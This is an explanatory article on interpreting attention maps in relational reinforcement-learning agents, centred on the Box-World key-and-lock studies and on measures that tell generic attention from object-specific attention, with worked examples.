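# Reading the attention of relational agents: which objects a trained agent links, and what its attention maps can show

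## How a relational agent uses attention

A relational agent is a program that has learned to act in an environment using a neural network that represents the scene as a set of entities and computes interactions between pairs of them before choosing an action. An entity may be a unit in a strategy game, a square of a chessboard, a cube on a table or a patch of an image. Many of these agents compute the interactions with attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models. Attention produces a table of weights, one for every pair of entities. Researchers look at these tables, called attention maps, to see which objects the agent links.

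### Agent, policy and value

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, describes a loop in which the agent observes the world, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time, called the return. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a = π(z), where z is an internal state that the agent updates after each observation. Many policies give a probability for each possible action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. In the agents discussed here, a neural network computes both the policy and an estimate of the value.

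A recent example is the agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026). Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and win by capturing the opponent's base, the "general". The agent received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and nothing during the game. For each cell, its policy output assigns probabilities to nine actions: pass, or send either half the units or all but one of them in one of four directions. Its value output predicts the chance of winning. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder.

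### Why a set of entities

The simplest policy network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes one list of numbers through layers of simple units. Each position in the list has a fixed meaning, so the first few numbers might describe cube 1 and the next few cube 2. This works badly for scenes with several objects, because the order of the cubes is arbitrary and a fixed-length list has no room for an extra cube.

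Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, proved that if neither the rewards nor the dynamics of a task depend on the order of the objects, the best policy does not depend on it either. An MLP has to learn to ignore the order from data, but a network that treats its input as a set ignores it from the start. In their simulated robot tasks, MLP policies trained on three switches failed completely on more than three, while set-based policies still worked with up to six. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested this more directly by shuffling the list of objects in Atari games without changing the scene. Their MLP agents lost 85–93% of their performance, and their transformer agents lost essentially none.

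That supports representing a scene as a set of entities more strongly than it supports computing relations between them. Zhou and colleagues also tried Deep Sets, which processes each entity separately, adds up the results and leaves any interaction to one small network at the end. It did about as well as attention on most tasks, but attention was clearly better at pushing three cubes when the cubes could collide. So a network with attention layers produces a full attention map even for a task that hardly requires it to relate objects. The entity format also does not guarantee a strong agent. On a scale where 1 is human level, the transformer of Derstroff and colleagues scored 0.54 with absolute screen positions and 1.10 with positions relative to the player's character. An agent that worked from raw pixels scored 0.69.

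Designers get their entities in different ways:

- From a list. *CarlHOI* (2026), a system in which simulated humanoids handle an object together, gives one vector each to the object, to every humanoid and to every piece of obstacle.
- From an image. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the picture through a small convolutional network and treated every position in the resulting grid as an entity, with its x and y coordinates attached. An entity here may be a bit of empty floor.
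- From a board. Straka and colleagues cut the Generals.io map into patches of 3×3 cells, and added two entities that hold the recent history of the opponent's army and land totals. In Leela Chess Zero, the chess engine that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied, each of the 64 squares is an entity.

### One attention step

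*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) set out the now standard form of attention, for use in machine translation, and Zambaldi and colleagues built it into a game-playing agent a year later. The network takes N entities, each with its own vector, and multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector for that entity. Loosely, the query encodes what sort of partner is relevant to the entity, the key encodes what sort of partner the entity is, and the value holds the content that other entities can receive from it. This "value" is unrelated to the value of a state.

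The network then compares every query with every key, including the entity's own, by a dot product: it multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the products. The result is large when the vectors point the same way. After a rescaling, a function called softmax turns the scores of each entity into weights, and the entity receives the average of all value vectors under those weights. In one line:

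A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values, one row per entity. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ is an N×N table whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of entity i's query with entity j's key. d is the number of entries in each key vector. Softmax works on each row separately. Row i of the result, A, is entity i's mixture of the value vectors.

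Dividing the scores by √d keeps them in a usable range. Suppose the components of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A dot product then sums d terms, each with variance 1, so it has variance d and a typical size of √d. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 64, so raw scores are typically around 8. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a gap of 8 between two of them would make one weight about 3,000 times the other. When the weights are this uneven, the gradients, the signals the network learns from, become extremely small. Dividing by 8 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7.

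In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda defines softmax as replacing each score x with eˣ, then dividing by the sum of these exponentials over the row. For example, in an invented scene with a robot hand, a cube and a switch, the hand's query gives scaled scores of 2 with the cube, 0 with the switch and 0 with the hand itself. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.39, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 (these add to 1.01 because of rounding). The hand receives 0.79 times the cube's value vector plus 0.11 times each of the other two.

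The size of a weight depends on the other scores in its row and on the number of entities. Scores of 7, 5 and 5 produce exactly the same weights as 2, 0 and 0, because only the differences between scores count, so a weight does not measure how good a match is on its own. A score of 2 against 0 for every other entity yields a weight of 0.79 among three entities, but only about 0.10 among the 64 squares of a chessboard.

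### Rows and columns

Suppose that the cube's query scores all three entities equally, and that the switch, like the hand, scores the cube at 2 and the others at 0. The full table of weights is then:

| Attending entity | Hand | Cube | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Cube | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Switch | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

Each row shows how much weight one entity gives to every entity, and each column shows how much weight one entity receives. A row always sums to 1, while a column can sum to anything between 0 and N. The cube's column sums to 1.91 out of a total of 3, so the cube receives nearly two thirds of all the weight in this table. Its own row is flat, which means it spreads its weight evenly across the entities, but the column sums don't show this.

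The designer sets some of the zeros in such tables. When a scene has fewer objects than the network has room for, *CarlHOI* masks out the empty slots. Vaswani and colleagues describe the usual masking method, which sets a score to minus infinity before the softmax so that the weight is exactly 0 whatever the network has learned.

Papers use conflicting terms for the two ends of an attention weight. Zambaldi and colleagues use "source" for the entity that attends, the row. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use "source" for the token that supplies the information, the column, and "destination" for the one that attends. Jenner and colleagues use "source" for the square a chess piece leaves. The arrows in the pictures of Zambaldi and colleagues can also confuse readers, because they run from the attending entity to the attended one, while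 information travels the other way. Zambaldi and colleagues also use the letter A for the gathered vectors, while Elhage and colleagues use it for the weights. Calling the row the "attending entity" and the column the "attended entity" avoids the ambiguity of "source".

### Heads, layers and the path to an action

A single table of weights gives each entity only one way to divide its attention. If the hand needs the cube's position for one purpose and the switch's state for another, a single table has to blend them. Transformers therefore run several attention computations in parallel, called heads. Each head has its own learned matrices and therefore its own table.

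Zambaldi and colleagues concatenate the outputs of all heads, pass them through a small MLP and add the result to the entity's previous vector. Because of this addition, called a residual connection, attention adds to the earlier vector rather than replacing it. Layer normalization then rescales the sum. The original transformer uses a plain matrix multiplication instead of the MLP, and Elhage and colleagues showed that in that version each head in effect makes its own separate addition to the entity's vector.

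The network repeats this procedure in several layers, which lets it link longer chains of objects as well as pairs. In the first layer, the cube's vector can take in information from an obstacle's vector. In the second, the hand's vector can take in information from the cube's, which by then includes some information about the obstacle. In Box-World, a puzzle of keys and locked boxes, agents needed more layers when the levels had longer dead ends.

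The number of attention tables grows with the number of layers and heads. The Generals.io agent has 7 layers of 8 heads, so it produces 56 tables per turn. Leela has 360 heads over 15 layers, and each head produces a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, for a total of about 1.5 million weights per chess position.

After the last layer, the network has to produce an action. Zambaldi and colleagues take the maximum of each vector component over all entities, and a small MLP turns the resulting summary into action probabilities and a value estimate. Derstroff and colleagues take the mean instead. *CarlHOI* adds a pooling token, an artificial entity that takes part in attention with the real ones and collects the summary. Leela scores each move from the final vectors of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. These choices affect which attention rows are worth reading, because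 a pooling token's row in the last layer shows directly what the summary gathers, while under a maximum or a mean every entity's row can matter.

### Why people read the weights, and what they want to know

The network already computes the attention weights in order to act, so saving them requires no further training or approximation. The weights in each row sum to one, which makes them easy to draw. Each weight also links two named objects, such as "hand" and "cube", so a person can check it against the scene, whereas a hidden activation in an MLP has no such label. Vaswani and colleagues noted as a side benefit that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and Zambaldi and colleagues presented interpretability as one of the strengths of their agent. However, Straka and colleagues found that most heads of the Generals.io agent had no clean interpretation, though they reported one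 whose weights seemed to follow the hidden position of the opponent's general.

A reader of an attention map wants to know which entities the weights link, and whether the link follows a particular object or relation as the scene changes or would look the same in any state. The reader usually also wants to know whether the agent's choice of action depends on that link. Answering one question does not answer the other, because the weight only scales a value vector, whose content the map does not show. The residual connection also carries the entity's old vector forward regardless of the weight, other heads add their own contributions, and later layers may not use the result.

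Straka and colleagues checked their head against the general's true position in 2,048 games. The match is evidence about what the weights link, but they say it does not establish the head's "causal role in the policy". Testing that role requires intervening in the network, as Jenner and colleagues did in chess when they set a single attention weight in Leela to zero and measured how far the odds of the correct move fell.

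## Recording the weights and naming the objects: the Box-World study

Jenner and colleagues had to find one attention weight among about 1.5 million in Leela before they could set it to zero. Naming the objects that a weight links is easy in chess, because each entity is a square and a square holds at most one piece. It is harder in other agents. The network stores its weights under indices, such as layer 2, head 1, row 37, column 62, and a person has to work out that row 37 is a red key and column 62 is the lock it opens. Researchers make this and several other choices before they draw any attention map, and these choices limit what the map can show.

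### Choices before the map

The designer of the agent usually decides what counts as an entity. Bramlage and Cortese (2020), in *Attention or memory?*, trained agents on seven Atari games and gave them named quantities, such as the height of the ball, instead of pictures. One of their maps covers eight quantities at four successive time steps, so it has 32 rows and 32 columns, each with a fixed label. When an agent works from a picture, its entities are positions in a grid and have no such labels. The same row of the map can stand for a key in one state and bare floor in the next, and the player's row changes with every move. Anyone who records the weights therefore also has to save the positions of the objects.

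An attention table for 100 grid cells contains 10,000 weights, many of them between two patches of floor. Researchers therefore pick a few rows to examine, and their choice can affect which heads stand out. They also pick a layer, and a label like "key" fits a cell best in the first layer, before attention mixes information between cells.

Averaging over heads leaves fewer maps to look at but can create a pattern that no head has. If one head gives 0.9 of a row's weight to a lock and another gives 0.9 to the player, their average gives at least 0.45 to each, which looks like a head that divides its attention between two objects.

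An attention map also depends on when it is recorded. In the game Breakout, Bramlage and Cortese saw one head concentrate on the positions of the ball and the player once the ball came close to the paddle. Before that, its weights were spread much more evenly. A map from early in the ball's flight would have made it seem that the head didn't favor any particular object.

### Keys, locks and dead ends

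Zambaldi and colleagues designed the puzzle Box-World so that an agent must work out which objects go together. The room is 12×12 pixels. The agent controls the player, a dark grey pixel that moves up, down, left or right. A coloured pixel on its own is a loose key, and the player picks it up by walking over it. These keys are unrelated to the key vectors of attention. Two coloured pixels side by side are a locked box. The right pixel is the lock, and its colour shows which key opens it. The left pixel is the content, usually another key. To open the box, the player walks over the lock while holding the matching key. One box contains the gem, a white pixel, and collecting the gem solves the level. A pixel in the top-left corner of the picture shows the key the player holds.

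Each level has exactly one sequence of boxes that leads to the gem, and can also have distractor boxes that lead to dead ends. A key may fit two locks, one on the path to the gem and one on a distractor branch, and it works only once, so opening the wrong box makes the level unsolvable. The agent receives +10 for the gem, +1 for each correct box and −1 for a distractor box, which also ends the level. The game draws the keys and locks at random from 20 of each and scatters them around the room, so the agent cannot learn a fixed route. An agent that moves at random solves 2.3% of levels with one box on the path and 0.0% of levels with four.

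During training the path had one to four boxes, with up to four distractor branches.

### From pixels to a table of weights

The picture first goes through two convolutional layers. Each slides a 2×2 window over its input, one position at a time. The first layer computes 12 features at each position, and the second computes 24. Appending the x and y coordinates of each grid cell to its 24 features gives a vector of 26 numbers. A picture of 12×12 pixels yields 10×10 = 100 cells if the layers do not pad the edges, and 144 if they do.

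The cells then pass through one or more attention blocks, each with 2 to 4 heads. The blocks share one set of learned matrices, so a given head uses the same query and key matrices in every block. Its table of attention weights still changes from block to block because each block updates the cells' vectors. The MLP that turns the pooled summary into an action has four layers.

Grid cells work as entities here because the agent sees the whole room. *Relational recurrent neural networks* (2018) describes a variant of Box-World in which the agent sees only a 5×5 window, so it has to relate many of the keys and locks in memory. An attention map over the visible cells would not show those links.

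### Reading the rows on the solution path

Zambaldi and colleagues looked up the rows that belong to relevant objects. Their figure covers five objects along the solution path of one level. Arrows run from each object to the entities it attends to, with more solid arrows for larger weights.

In one head, each key attended mostly to the locks it can open, and in another, mostly to the player. Zambaldi and colleagues suggest that this second link may measure where the object lies relative to the player, which would help with navigation. They do not report which block the rows come from, the size of the weights, or the number of levels they examined.

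The choice of rows makes the agent's problem look simpler than it is. A person who knew the solution picked out the objects on the path, but the agent has to find the path itself. If keys on the distractor branches attend to their locks in the same way, the head marks which key fits which lock but not which box to open. The description of the first head suggests this. Zambaldi and colleagues write that its weights reflect the options available once the player has a key, and where a key fits two locks, one of those options is a dead end. Another part of the network has to determine which option the agent takes. This is consistent with their finding that agents needed more blocks when the dead ends were longer.

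In the abstract of the version published a year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Inductive Biases*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2019) make the larger claim that the agent's internal representations reflected the structure of the problem and "the agent's intentions". The key-to-lock weights are decent evidence for the structure. For intentions, one would want weights that differ between the lock the player is about to open and the other lock that the same key fits.

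### Same colour or same function?

The input gives each pixel's red, green and blue values, and a key has the same values as the lock it opens. A head could therefore link the two by matching similar vectors, without the agent having learned anything about unlocking. Matching alone would make a key attend to itself at least as strongly as to its lock, so a head that links the key more strongly to its lock must also use something else. It might use the coloured pixel to the lock's left, but then it would still be identifying the lock by appearance, as the object of the same colour on the right of a pair.

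Zambaldi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with one-hot codes in place of colours. A one-hot code is a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the item. They assigned keys to locks arbitrarily, so key 3 might open lock 17. Any two different one-hot codes are equally far apart, so the agent can't infer from a key's code which lock it opens and can only learn the pairs from experience.

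They report evidence for four patterns in this setting:

1. Keys attend to the locks they can open.
2. Locks attend to the keys that open them.
3. All objects attend to the player's location.
4. The player and the gem attend to each other and to themselves.

The first pattern is the important one, because colour matching cannot produce it. An agent of this kind can evidently learn which key goes with which lock and express the pairing in its attention weights. However, the one-hot agent needs a different input layer from the colour agent and separate training, so its weights do not show whether the head in the colour agent did more than match colours. The colour agent has little reason to learn the pairing any other way, because the colours in the image already show which key fits which lock.

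The second and fourth patterns come from the rows for the locks, the player and the gem, which the colour analysis had not described. The third pattern is hard to interpret as a relation, because if every object attends to the player, a key's row in that head contains nothing specific to the key.

### What the agent can do

Zambaldi and colleagues compared the relational agent with a control agent that had convolutional blocks instead of attention blocks. Convolutions combine neighbouring cells, so the control needs many steps to combine information from two distant objects. The generalization tests in the lower rows of the table used the trained agents without further training.

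| Levels | Relational agent solved | Control agent solved |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training, 1–4 boxes on the path | over 98% | under 75% |
| 6 boxes on the path | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 or 10 boxes on the path | over 88% | 0% |
| Key-lock pairs never needed to reach the gem in training | 97% | 13% |

These large differences make it plausible that the relational agent learned a rule it can apply repeatedly. Zambaldi and colleagues argue that if the attention weights express a general notion of "unlocks", the agent should handle longer paths and new pairs, and it did.

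The last row is weaker support for this than it looks. The withheld pairs did occur in training, on the distractor branches, so the agent had seen them and could even have opened those boxes. With colour pictures, an agent that matches colours would also pass the test without any idea of unlocking. (The control's 13% does suggest that the convolutional network had not found even that shortcut in a form that transfers.)

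The comparison is also between whole architectures, and replacing every attention block removes all the heads at once, along with anything they do that is unrelated to keys and locks. The table is therefore good evidence that attention between distant cells helps in Box-World, but it gives very little evidence about whether the head in the picture is the one that helps.

### Nine cells for one lock

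After two 2×2 convolutions in a row, each cell covers a 3×3 square of pixels. A lock in the middle of the room therefore appears in nine cells, and researchers must choose which one to label "the lock". Clift, Doryn and colleagues (2019), in *Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer*, chose the cell whose square has the lock at its centre. They found a strong relation between cells and their central pixels in trained agents, and assumed it when they drew their maps.

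Even then, the lock's cell includes the pixel to its left, which is the content of the box. Suppose a red key opens a box with a blue key inside, and the red key's row has a large weight in the lock's column. That column's cell describes both the red lock and the blue key, so the map does not show which of them made the score high. It also does not show whether the red key's vector takes in the information that the key fits this lock or that opening the lock gives the blue key, and the second would be much closer to planning.

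The overlap also distorts the size of the weights. If a head scored all nine cells equally and gave no weight to the rest of the room, each cell would get a weight of only 0.11, even though all the attention went to the lock. Adding the nine weights fixes this, but the sum may then include attention to a neighbouring object.

Kucuksubasi and Surer (2020), in *Relational-Grid-World*, ran into the same problem. They trained a relational agent with four heads on very short Box-World levels, the simplest with only one locked box, and published a heat map of the second head's attention in one such level. They read the player's attention rather than the keys'. The player attended strongly to the loose red key and to itself, but also to empty cells around both. They attributed this to convolution windows larger than one pixel and expected the attention to empty cells to vanish with more training.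 The explanation is convincing, but the prediction is less so, because the window for a cell next to the key also covers the key, and the network may have no reason to prefer the key's own cell.

Clift and colleagues provide the closest replication. Their version of the relational agent solved over 93% of standard levels, with up to five boxes on the path, after 2.35 billion steps of training on a 9×9 board. They also report that the original experiments ended every level after 120 steps, a cap that Zambaldi and colleagues' paper does not mention. Clift and colleagues left out the cap because it acts as a hidden curriculum by filling the agent's early training with the first tasks of a level, such as picking up the loose key.

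They read the attention weights of a modified agent, which has two ordinary heads and an extra one that relates three entities at a time. They trained it on a harder puzzle in which the gem has two locks. The board has 7×9 tiles plus a column for the keys in hand, which the convolutions reduce to 40 cells because they have no padding.

In the first block, one ordinary head tracked the keys the player held. At the start of a level, every cell divided its attention among four cells at the right edge, next to the column that shows them. When the player picked up the first key, the attention moved to the cell nearest the first slot, and after the second key it covered the cells nearest the first two slots. The other head linked tiles of the same colour, much as Zambaldi and colleagues had found. This agent also worked from colour pictures, so the colour confound applies here too.

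Clift and colleagues had to read the extra head's weights from the second block. This head gathers information from two additional entities that represent no tile, and in the first block those entities do not yet contain anything about the current level. Clift and colleagues also report doubling the scores before the softmax to adjust some maps for print. In the invented scene with the hand, the cube and the switch, this would raise the cube's weight in the hand's row from 0.79 to 0.96.

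Clift and colleagues call their answers "anecdotal" because they come from watching recorded levels. They trained four such agents and found similar patterns in all of them, but the roles of the heads varied between agents. A finding such as "Head 2 links matching colours" therefore applies only to one trained network, and anyone who retrains the agent has to find the corresponding head again.

### Which cells reach the action

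After the last block, the network of Zambaldi and colleagues takes the maximum of each vector component over all cells. Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, expresses this maximum as another set of weights, where the cell with the largest number for a component gets a weight of 1 for that component and all the others get 0. The summary can thus combine components from many cells.

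The vectors have 26 components, so, leaving ties aside, at most 26 of the 100 or more cells can contribute directly to the summary at a given step. Other cells can still matter if the contributing cells gathered information from them. But in the last block, the attention row of a cell that contributes no component does not affect the action, however clear its pattern looks. Recording which cells contribute would be as easy as recording the attention weights, but Zambaldi and colleagues do not report this, so it is unclear how often the keys on the solution path were among them.

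An experiment by Brothers suggests that the choice between objects and pixels affects how well an agent learns, as well as how its attention map looks. Brothers trained agents on small Box-World levels, 7×7 pixels with two boxes on the path. The input listed either only the objects, at most 8 entities, or every pixel plus the key in hand, 50 entities in all. Of four ways to pool the entities, max-pooling performed best with the short list and worst with the long one. Brothers points out that the gem is white, the highest possible value in every colour channel, which suits max-pooling. The floor is light grey, with values nearly as high, and this probably hurt max-pooling when the list included floor pixels.

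The method that lost the least in the long format replaces the maximum with a final attention step, where one query weights all the entities. As with a pooling token, a single row of the attention map then shows how much weight each entity gets in the summary.

None of these Box-World studies reports cutting an attention link. A test of the key-to-lock head would set the weights from a key to its lock to zero and check whether the player still goes to that lock. The key and the lock have nine cells each, so the test would zero up to 81 weights in each head and block.

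## Telling generic attention from attention tied to particular objects

In the Box-World agents trained on one-hot codes, Zambaldi and colleagues found that keys attend to the locks they open and that every object attends to the player. Drawn as arrows, the two patterns look much alike, because both link a key to something that matters for the puzzle. Only the arrow to the lock depends on which key is attending, and a single row of weights can't show that.

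Suppose a level has two keys, A and B, and each key divides its attention among four entities: the agent's player, two locks and a piece of wall.

| Head | Attending entity | Agent | Lock A | Lock B | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | Key A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 1 | Key B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 2 | Key A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 2 | Key B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

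The correlation coefficient compares two rows, a and b. Since each row sums to 1, its mean is 1/N, and

r = Σⱼ (aⱼ − 1/N)(bⱼ − 1/N) / √( Σⱼ (aⱼ − 1/N)² · Σⱼ (bⱼ − 1/N)² )

The two rows of Head 1 are identical, so r = 1. For Head 2, the numerator is −0.09 and the denominator is 0.27, so r = −1/3. With N entities, two rows of this shape that favour different entities have a correlation of −1/(N − 1). For the 64 squares of a chessboard, the correlation is −1/63, or practically zero.

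### Four meanings of "generic"

People call attention generic for at least four reasons:

- **The weights are nearly uniform.** Every entity gets about 1/N, and the head passes on something close to the plain average of all value vectors.
- **The map is the same in every state.** Many heads in language models attend to the current word or its neighbours, whatever the sentence. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, averaged each head's map over many texts and saw this diagonal pattern in about 90% of the averages.
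- **The map is the same for every attending entity.** All rows look alike, as in Head 1.
- **One entity is a sink.** It collects large weights although the head takes little useful information from it, which gives a head somewhere to put its weight when it has nothing to fetch. In about 40% of the heads that Hassid and colleagues averaged, most of the weight fell on special tokens that mark the start or the boundaries of a text.

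A head can be generic in one of these ways and not in the others. A head that attends to the previous word has the same map in every sentence, but each row of that map attends to a different word. In the head from Clift and colleagues that tracked the keys the agent held, the rows were alike but changed with the state.

Attention weights alone do not identify a sink. If every key assigns a weight of 0.7 to the player, the attention may carry the player's position, which would be needed to compute distances, or the player may just be receiving unused weight. The map is the same in both cases, and only the value vectors or an intervention can distinguish them.

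### The same by object, different by position

Whether a map "stays the same" from one state to the next also depends on how the researcher labels its columns. Suppose the four entities of the example stand in four grid cells. In level 1, cells 1 to 4 hold the agent, lock A, lock B and the wall. In level 2 they hold the wall, lock B, lock A and the agent. Add a Head 3 that gives 0.7 to cell 1, whatever stands there. The correlation of key A's row between the two levels is then:

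| Head | Columns labelled by object | Columns labelled by cell |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attends to the agent | 1 | −1/3 |
| Head 2, attends to the matching lock | 1 | −1/3 |
| Head 3, attends to cell 1 | −1/3 | 1 |

Labelling the attention maps by object makes Heads 1 and 2 look constant and Head 3 look changeable, while labelling them by cell does the reverse. An agent that works from pictures produces its maps by cell, so a researcher who averages or correlates the raw maps will see Head 3 as generic and miss that Head 1 does the same thing in every level.

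Neither labelling separates Head 1 from Head 2. Comparing the rows of key A and key B within a level does separate them, giving 1 for Head 1 and −1/3 for Head 2. The labels do not affect this comparison, because relabelling the columns reorders both rows in the same way.

Published attention maps often don't show whether an agent's attention is generic or tied to particular objects. *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture* (2019) introduced the PrediNet, a network module in which each head computes two attention masks and so picks out a pair of objects. For the game Ms Pacman, the paper shows the masks of 4 selected heads out of the 16 in one selected agent. The maze and its pellets do not move, so a mask that lies on a pellet may be tied to the pellet or to that part of the screen. The ghosts would make a better test because they move.

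Studies of language models show the same dependence on labels. Hassid and colleagues averaged maps by position, so that the fifth row is always the fifth token. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged by token type instead, where a type is an entry in the model's vocabulary, such as "October". Their average map has the entries

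P(s, t) = the mean attention that a token of type s gives to tokens of type t.

Averages by position perfectly capture a head that always attends to the previous word. When Adler and colleagues ranked heads by how far they deviate from the type average, such positional heads appeared alongside heads that learn from the current prompt.

Types are a natural choice for Box-World, where they could be labels such as "key 3" and "lock 17". Head 2 would then match its type average exactly, because each key always attends to the same lock. With these labels, the head is generic in the sense that its attention depends only on the types of the two objects and not on the current state, though its rows still differ from key to key. A head that reflected the agent's intentions would give more weight to the lock the player is about to open than to another lock the same key fits. The type average would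 give both locks about the same weight, so subtracting it is a way to look for such heads.

### Measures

Entropy measures how evenly a row spreads its weight:

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ ln aⱼ

The entropy of an attention row is 0 when one entity gets all the attention and ln N when all N entities get the same amount. Dividing it by ln N makes scenes with different numbers of entities comparable. Every row in the example has an entropy of 0.94, against a maximum of ln 4 = 1.39. Entropy detects uniform attention, but it is the same for Head 1 and Head 2.

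Attention mass needs a baseline too. If an object covers k of N entities, uniform attention gives it k/N. A weight of 0.7 on one of four entities is 2.8 times the uniform share, and a weight of 0.10 on one chess square is 6.4 times. A Box-World lock that appears in nine of 100 cells has a baseline of 0.09, so a total weight of 0.27 on those cells is only three times that baseline.

Correlation ignores the size of the differences in a row. The row (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24) is almost uniform, with an entropy within 0.2% of the maximum, yet its correlation with (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is exactly 1. For a perfectly uniform row, the correlation formula divides zero by zero. Reporting entropy alongside any correlation therefore makes sense.

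For changes between states, *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), by Vig and Belinkov, proposed a score called attention variability. The authors wanted to separate heads that respond to the content of a text from heads that respond only to position. Their formula covers GPT-2, where a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) extends it to maps in which every entity can attend to every other, which is the usual case in relational agents:

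V = Σₓ Σᵢ Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ(x) − Āᵢⱼ| / ( 2 · Σₓ Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(x) )

Here x runs over the recorded states, and Āᵢⱼ is the average weight from entity i to entity j. Key A's row in Head 1 has V = 0 with object labels. With cell labels, the row's average over the two levels is (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4). Each level's weights differ from that average by a total of 0.6, and V = 0.3.

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, compared two other scores. One is the variance, the average squared difference between a head's map and its mean map. The other uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each row, the average KL divergence from the mean row works out to a difference between two entropies:

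average KL = H(mean row) − mean of H(row)

The same calculation works over attending entities instead of states. In Head 2, the mean of the rows for key A and key B is (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), with an entropy of 1.19. Each row has an entropy of 0.94, so the score is 0.25, compared with 0 for Head 1.

The formula also shows that averaging the maps before computing the entropy can mislead. A head that attends sharply to a different object in every state has a nearly flat mean map, so it looks like a head that spreads its weight evenly.

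All these difference scores are lower for diffuse heads, even when the heads change their target completely. Suppose one head moves a weight of 0.7 from one lock to another between two states, and a second head moves a weight of 0.28 in the same way, with all its other weights at 0.24. The correlation between the two states is −1/3 for both heads, but the squared differences from the mean add up to 0.18 for the sharp head and 0.0008 for the diffuse one, a factor of 225. Li and colleagues found that the quarter of heads with the lowest variance were more diffuse, with a normalized entropy of 0.837, against 0.678 for the other heads in the same layers.

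Subtracting the mean map shows where a head's attention differs from its average, as well as by how much. Subtracting the mean row of the two keys from key A's row gives all zeros for Head 1 and (0, 0.3, −0.3, 0) for Head 2. In Head 2, key A's attention is therefore higher than average to lock A and lower than average to lock B.

A complication is that scenes contain different objects. Adler and colleagues handle the equivalent problem in text by averaging a weight only over the texts in which the attended type occurs. They then rescale the averages over the types that are present:

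expected weight from s to t = W(s, t) / Σ W(s, t′), with t′ running over the types in the scene

For key A in Head 2, the average weights are 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. In a level without lock A, the other three are rescaled to sum to 1, so each has an expected weight of 1/3. If the recorded weight on the player in that level is 0.8, the head gives the player 0.47 more than expected. Without the rescaling, every other object would appear to receive unusually high attention just because the lock was missing.

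### A chess network with two kinds of attention score

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, measured correlations between and within states in a network that plays chess. The results are unusually easy to interpret because each attention score is the sum of a content part, which is the ordinary dot product of query and key, and a "geometric attention bias", which is a number for each pair of squares. The network computes this bias from a compressed summary of the whole board by mixing learned templates. It then applies the softmax to the sum.

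The measurements come from Maia-3, a version trained to predict human players' moves, which it does correctly 57.1% of the time. Monroe and colleagues ran it on 30,000 positions from online blitz games. For each part, they correlated both the rows of the same square in different positions and the rows of different squares in the same position, and averaged the results over heads.

| Average correlation of rows | Geometric part | Content part |
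|---|---|---|
| Same square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The geometric part has mostly the same map in every position, but its rows differ from square to square. This would be expected if it encodes how pieces move, since a rook on c1 and a rook on f7 can reach mostly different squares. The content part changes from position to position, but its rows are nearly alike within each position. On average, it marks some squares as important for the whole board.

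The dot product does comparatively little here to distinguish one attending square from another, even though it is the part that can match a particular query with a particular key. A map of the content part alone would show attention concentrated on important pieces, and a reader who looked at a single row could easily mistake this for a relation between two pieces.

The content and geometric parts together produce the links between particular pieces. Monroe and colleagues give the example of a white rook on c1. The content part highlights several important pieces, and the geometric part highlights the squares a rook's move away. Combined, they highlight a pinned black knight on c5. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so adding two scores multiplies their effects. For illustration, if each part gives 2 to the squares it highlights and 0 to the rest, a square that both highlight gets e⁴ ≈ 55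 before rescaling, a square that only one highlights gets e² ≈ 7, and the others get 1.

There are three reasons not to apply these numbers to other agents. They are averages, so some heads may well pair squares through the content part. They also describe the two parts before the softmax, not the final weights. And the design encourages the split, because a network that can represent geometry in the bias can rely less on the dot product for it. The agent of Zambaldi and colleagues has no such bias and gets its positions from coordinates in each entity's vector, so its queries and keys have to represent both content and geometry.

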